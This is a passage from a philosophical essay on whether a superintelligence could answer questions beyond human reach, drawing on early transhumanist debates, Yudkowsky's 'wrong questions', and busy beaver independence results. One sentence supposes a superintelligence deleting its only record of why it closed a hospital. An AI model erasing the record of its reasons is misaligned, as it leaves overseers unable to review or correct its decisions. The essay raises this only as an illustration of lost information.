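That exception weakens Sullivan's case, because he accepted that there was at least one question his argument about computers didn't cover and gave no reason to think it was the only one. He could still say that all minds comprehend the same things if the Powers couldn't answer this question either. He took roughly that position in a reply to Yudkowsky on 9 December. He didn't expect the question to be answered, and wrote, "The universe exists." He may have been right, but universality doesn't show that he was, because it concerns which computations a mind can carry out, and nobody has shown that the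 First Cause is a matter of computation.

Yudkowsky claimed less than the phrase "solving the First Cause" suggests. When someone on the list asked why there is something rather than nothing, he answered, "I don't know." But he inferred that, because something exists, there must be "self-justifying causes". He illustrated the term with the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, so Santa Claus exists.

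John K. Clark (1996) pointed out that the same trick proves there is no Santa Claus, so it reveals only a fault in the logic. He also complained that a self-justifying cause amounts to saying that the reason the universe exists is the reason the universe exists, and suggested there may be no reason at all. Yudkowsky replied that he had only been defining the term and didn't think the First Cause worked that way. Another participant, Eric Watt Forste, considered "self-justifying" empty because justification is a relation between two different things. Yudkowsky rejected this objection but stressed that he had explicitly denied having a solution.

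If Forste was right, we can't say what a Power would know once it had "solved" the First Cause. "Solving the First Cause" would be like "finding the largest prime number", Clark's example in the same message of a computation that doesn't exist. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, so a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

Yudkowsky thought a related question would affect what the Powers did. People justify one goal by another. For example, you cross the room to get a tissue, and you want the tissue because your nose itches. He expected a mind that questioned all its goals in this way to look for one that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life and compared to the First Cause. "If our lives have any objective meaning, the Powers will know that," he wrote. A reader called Hara Ra told him that the discussion became theology if you replaced "Powers" with "God".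 That seems a fair criticism of the sentence about objective meaning, but it would be an odd criticism of a claim that the Powers will be quick at arithmetic.

Sullivan didn't expect an answer about the Meaning of Life either. If there is no answer, a superintelligence would find none and have to act on goals it couldn't justify any further, as people do. Its ultimate reason for making park benches would be that it wanted park benches. This reason might appall people, but they would have no trouble understanding it.

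### Would a better mind solve the mysteries?

Many transhumanists have hoped that superintelligence would answer questions that humans have failed to answer. In another message from 1996, Yudkowsky advised leaving any problem that could arise only after transhumans existed to them, since the Powers would find "such simple and obvious solutions". *Appendix to "Towards a Theory of Ignorance"* (2009), a transhumanist blog post, applies this hope to Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries. Its writer expects that superintelligent beings will almost certainly redraw the boundary between the two, and that they will discover things that modern humans "cannot even be baffled" by. The writer also recalls, without being able to cite a source, that Bostrom chose to work mainly on the future because superintelligent machines would quickly solve many of philosophy's persistent puzzles.

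Chomsky's mysteries are questions beyond the reach of a particular kind of mind, so a superintelligence could solve some of ours. But suppose it solved the mystery of consciousness and tried to tell us the answer. If we understood it, consciousness had been a hard problem all along, and we were wrong to call it a mystery. If we didn't, it would still be a mystery to us, even though we knew somebody else had solved it. Either way, no mystery would have turned into a problem for us. The blogger can avoid this conclusion, because the post counts technologically enhanced people as superintelligent beings too. Someone might be unable to understand the answer, have her brain improved, and then understand it. But that would confirm that her old brain wasn't capable of understanding it.

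The blogger also describes an older meaning of "mystery", from the philosopher Gabriel Marcel. As a theologian explains, "While a problem can be solved, a mystery is inexhaustible." Building a more intelligent mind wouldn't help solve a mystery in this sense.

Horgan imagines the cleverest solver possible, a godlike computer at the end of time, trying to work out why there is something rather than nothing. It fails and goes "bonkers", because the question has no answer that even God could find. Horgan says he remembers being this computer during a drug trip in 1981, and he admits that he could be wrong. He contrasts his view with Deutsch's view that every problem can be solved.

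Horgan and Deutsch disagree about whether the last question has an answer, but neither view supports the strong claim, which requires a question that humans cannot answer and some other mind can. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand whatever a superintelligence does, while if Horgan is right, no mind can answer the question.

### Questions that rest on a mistake

By 2008 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to find a First Cause. In *Wrong Questions* he argued that some questions can't be answered on their own terms because the person asking is confused. The sign of such a question is that you can't imagine any concrete state of the world that would answer it. He thought "Why does anything exist?" was probably one of these. He said he didn't know how to resolve it, but he guessed that the answer would "not consist of some grand triumphant First Cause" and that the question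 would go away once he understood how his own mind had produced it.

Free will was another of his examples. *Righting a Wrong Question* recommends replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I *think* I have free will?", which must have an answer even if nobody has free will. One reader of *Wrong Questions* suggested that when you are deciding between tea and coffee, both feel open to you because you don't yet know which you will choose. They would feel open even if the state of your brain had already determined your choice.

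A superintelligence might know enough about our brains to explain exactly why a question grips us. *Dissolving the Question* argues that proving a question meaningless isn't enough, because we also need to know what goes on in the head of someone who asks it. This standard is useful because it would protect people from having their questions dismissed without explanation. If a machine dismissed the question "Why did you close the hospital?" as confused, people could insist that it explain what the confusion was and how they had fallen into it.

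It is less clear that the method works on the question of why anything exists. A reader of *Righting a Wrong Question* asked himself why he thought there was something instead of nothing, and answered that he seemed to be experiencing something. When he asked why it seemed that way, the only answer he could find was that he was experiencing something. We can explain why people believe in free will without assuming that anyone has it, but any explanation of why they believe that something exists will assume that brains, or at least people, exist. A superintelligence could therefore explain why we ask the question without making us any less inclined to ask it.

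A more intelligent mind looking for an ultimate explanation would get further than we can, but it would have the same few options as any other mind. In *Explain/Worship/Ignore?*, Yudkowsky imagines asking for an explanation of life and getting chemistry, then asking about chemistry and getting atoms, and so on back to the Big Bang. The chain may go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at something that nothing else explains. He mocks the wish for an "Explanation That Needs No Explanation" as a form of worship, although he had inferred something very similar in 1996. When a reader asked why the chain couldn't be infinite, he answered that he would then want to know why *this* infinite chain existed and not another.

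Yudkowsky's test for a wrong question depends on what the questioner can imagine, which is a serious weakness. In 1638 Galileo noticed that every whole number has a square, so there seem to be as many squares as whole numbers, even though most whole numbers aren't squares. He concluded that words like "greater" and "equal" don't apply to infinite quantities, so in effect he considered it a mistake to ask whether one infinity is larger than another. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, using a definition of "more" that Galileo didn't have.

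A question can seem confused because the questioner lacks a concept. If some answer were permanently beyond human minds, we probably couldn't imagine it, and the question would fail Yudkowsky's test just as a confused one does. Yudkowsky says that in his experience unanswerable questions are "always solvable", but this may only reflect which ones he had managed to solve.

### Questions that the axioms leave open

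Other questions are clear and have definite answers that a particular set of axioms can't establish. The best examples come from the busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962. You choose a number of rules, *n*, and look for the Turing machine with that many rules that runs longest before it stops (Quanta Magazine, 2025). (Mathematicians usually count "states" instead of rules.) BB(*n*) is the number of steps that machine takes. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is more than 47 million. BB(*n*) is always a definite whole number, because there are only finitely many machines of each size, so one of those that stop must run at least as long as all the others.

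Mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics from a standard list of axioms for set theory. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a machine, M, that stops if and only if those axioms lead to a contradiction. M could do this by checking every possible proof in turn. Suppose M has *k* states and the axioms are consistent, so M never stops.

Suppose the axioms could prove that BB(*k*) is some number N. We could then, in principle, run M for N steps and see that it was still going. No *k*-state machine that stops runs for longer than N steps, so we could conclude that M never stops, and so the axioms never lead to a contradiction. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. So they can't prove the value of BB(*k*), or of BB for any larger number.

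Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, were the first to put a figure on this, by describing a machine with 7,910 states. Other people have since found much smaller machines whose behavior the axioms can't settle, and bbchallenge's *Logical independence* keeps a list:

| Date | States |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 |
| July 2023 | 745 |
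| July 2024 | 643 |
| August 2025 | 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 |

The people who found the last two machines had help from ChatGPT. bbchallenge cautions that only some of the entries have been formally verified, and that the original machine relies on a result with no published proof.

The true limit may be far lower. Aaronson (2025), in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, suggests that standard set theory might fail to determine the Busy Beaver number for machines with seven, eight or nine states. He was reacting to news that BB(6) is larger than a tower of ten million 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below it. Neither a person nor a superintelligence could write that number out in ordinary digits.

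A superintelligence could prove more by adopting more axioms. If it assumed that standard set theory is consistent, for example, it could immediately prove that M never stops. People can make that assumption too, and most mathematicians probably do. But Aaronson's argument also applies to the longer list of axioms, which can still establish only finitely many values of BB. So a superintelligence that ran on a computer might know BB(7) when we didn't, but no list of axioms that it could write out would let it prove every value.

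If a superintelligence proved the value of BB(7) from a new axiom, people could check the proof with a program like Lean, but they would still have to decide whether to believe the axiom. Perhaps the superintelligence could see that the axiom was true but could never get a human to see why. The strong claim needs an example like that, but the difficulty would come from the axiom. The fact that set theory leaves questions open gives us no reason to think that any such axiom exists.

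### Lost answers and missing facts

Yudkowsky uses the question of what Queen Elizabeth I was thinking when she woke up on her fortieth birthday as an example of one that is not confused. We can easily imagine answers, and one of them is true, but nobody wrote it down.

A superintelligence might make better use of the surviving evidence than historians do, and people have sometimes been wrong about what was lost. In 2023 researchers used X-ray scans and machine learning to read a word inside a scroll that Vesuvius had burned to charcoal in AD 79, which nobody could have unrolled without destroying it. But no amount of intelligence can determine which of two answers is right from evidence that fits both equally well. If the queen was equally likely to have been thinking about Spain or about her teeth, and either thought would have led to the same letters and the same behavior at breakfast,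 the odds stay even. No machine can catch up with the light that left her palace windows that morning in September 1573, which is now about 453 light years away.

Lost information can also make a machine's decision impossible to explain. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators couldn't read the messages that OpenAI had erased. If a superintelligence deleted its only record of why it closed a hospital, even it might not know the reason. The closure would then be impossible to explain for the same reason as the queen's thoughts, which were presumably ordinary.

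We can have all the information about some questions and still find no fact that settles them. A tree falls in a deserted forest. One person says it makes a sound, because the air vibrates, and another says it doesn't, because nobody hears anything. They agree about everything that happened in the forest. A superintelligence could track every molecule of air without learning who was right. It could point out that they mean different things by "sound" and suggest that they use two words.

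Some questions seem unanswerable because they are vague. A reader of *Wrong Questions* asked to what extent "underconsumption" had caused the Great Depression, and thought that no experiment could tell us, even with a time machine. But he then described one that could: rerun history a million times, put money into carefully chosen wallets in half of the runs, and compare the results. Nobody can do this, but describing the experiment turns an argument about the word "cause" into a question about what would have happened. A superintelligence might be able to estimate the answer with simulations, and people could understand the result because they invented the experiment.

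Some moral questions may also have no correct answer. Suppose there is no truth about whether the hospital decision should depend on deaths or on years of life. A superintelligence that counted years would then be making a choice, not seeing a fact that we had missed. People could fully understand that choice and still object to it.

### Answers that only another mind could have

The strong claim requires a question whose answer some mind could understand but no human ever could. For the people Nagel imagines, who have a permanent mental age of nine, "Why do things fall?" is such a question. McGinn believes that "How does the brain produce consciousness?" is such a question for the rest of us, but philosophers dispute this, and no example is universally accepted.

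A superintelligence might be able to give us evidence that it had an answer like this. Suppose it studies brain scans of patients who can't move or speak, and states which of them are conscious. Later 200 of them recover, and doctors ask each one about a conversation held at their bedside. If the machine was right about 198 of them, it must know something that we don't. If every human pupil then failed to learn its theory, the failure would be stronger evidence for the claim, because we would have reason to think there was something to learn.

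Even this wouldn't be conclusive. The machine might have no theory, only an enormous number of patterns that happen to distinguish conscious brains from unconscious ones. Like a chess tablebase, it would then have no explanation for people to learn.

When we ask why a superintelligence made a decision, there is usually a reason, which people either could come to understand or never could. The question is rarely confused, because we can imagine plenty of answers, such as "to save money". Our axioms can settle it, because the machine reached its decision in a limited number of steps, which a copy could retrace. The information survives if people kept the records. Occasionally there is no fact to find, for example if the machine tossed a coin to choose between two equally good options.

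The no-answer argument therefore doesn't help much with decisions. It does count against anyone who imagines a mind that knows everything, or who is sure that the Powers would solve the First Cause. But the examples that make it convincing, such as the largest prime, are quite unlike a machine's reasons for closing a hospital. For the same reason, the fact that some questions have no answer doesn't support the strong claim either.

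The charge of mysticism is fair against people who assume, without giving a reason, that a superintelligence could reach some answers that we never could. It doesn't apply to McGinn, who argued from what he took to be the limits of introspection and perception, although his argument may well fail. Others who think a superintelligence's reasons are beyond us would also need to argue that such answers exist and that its decisions would depend on them.
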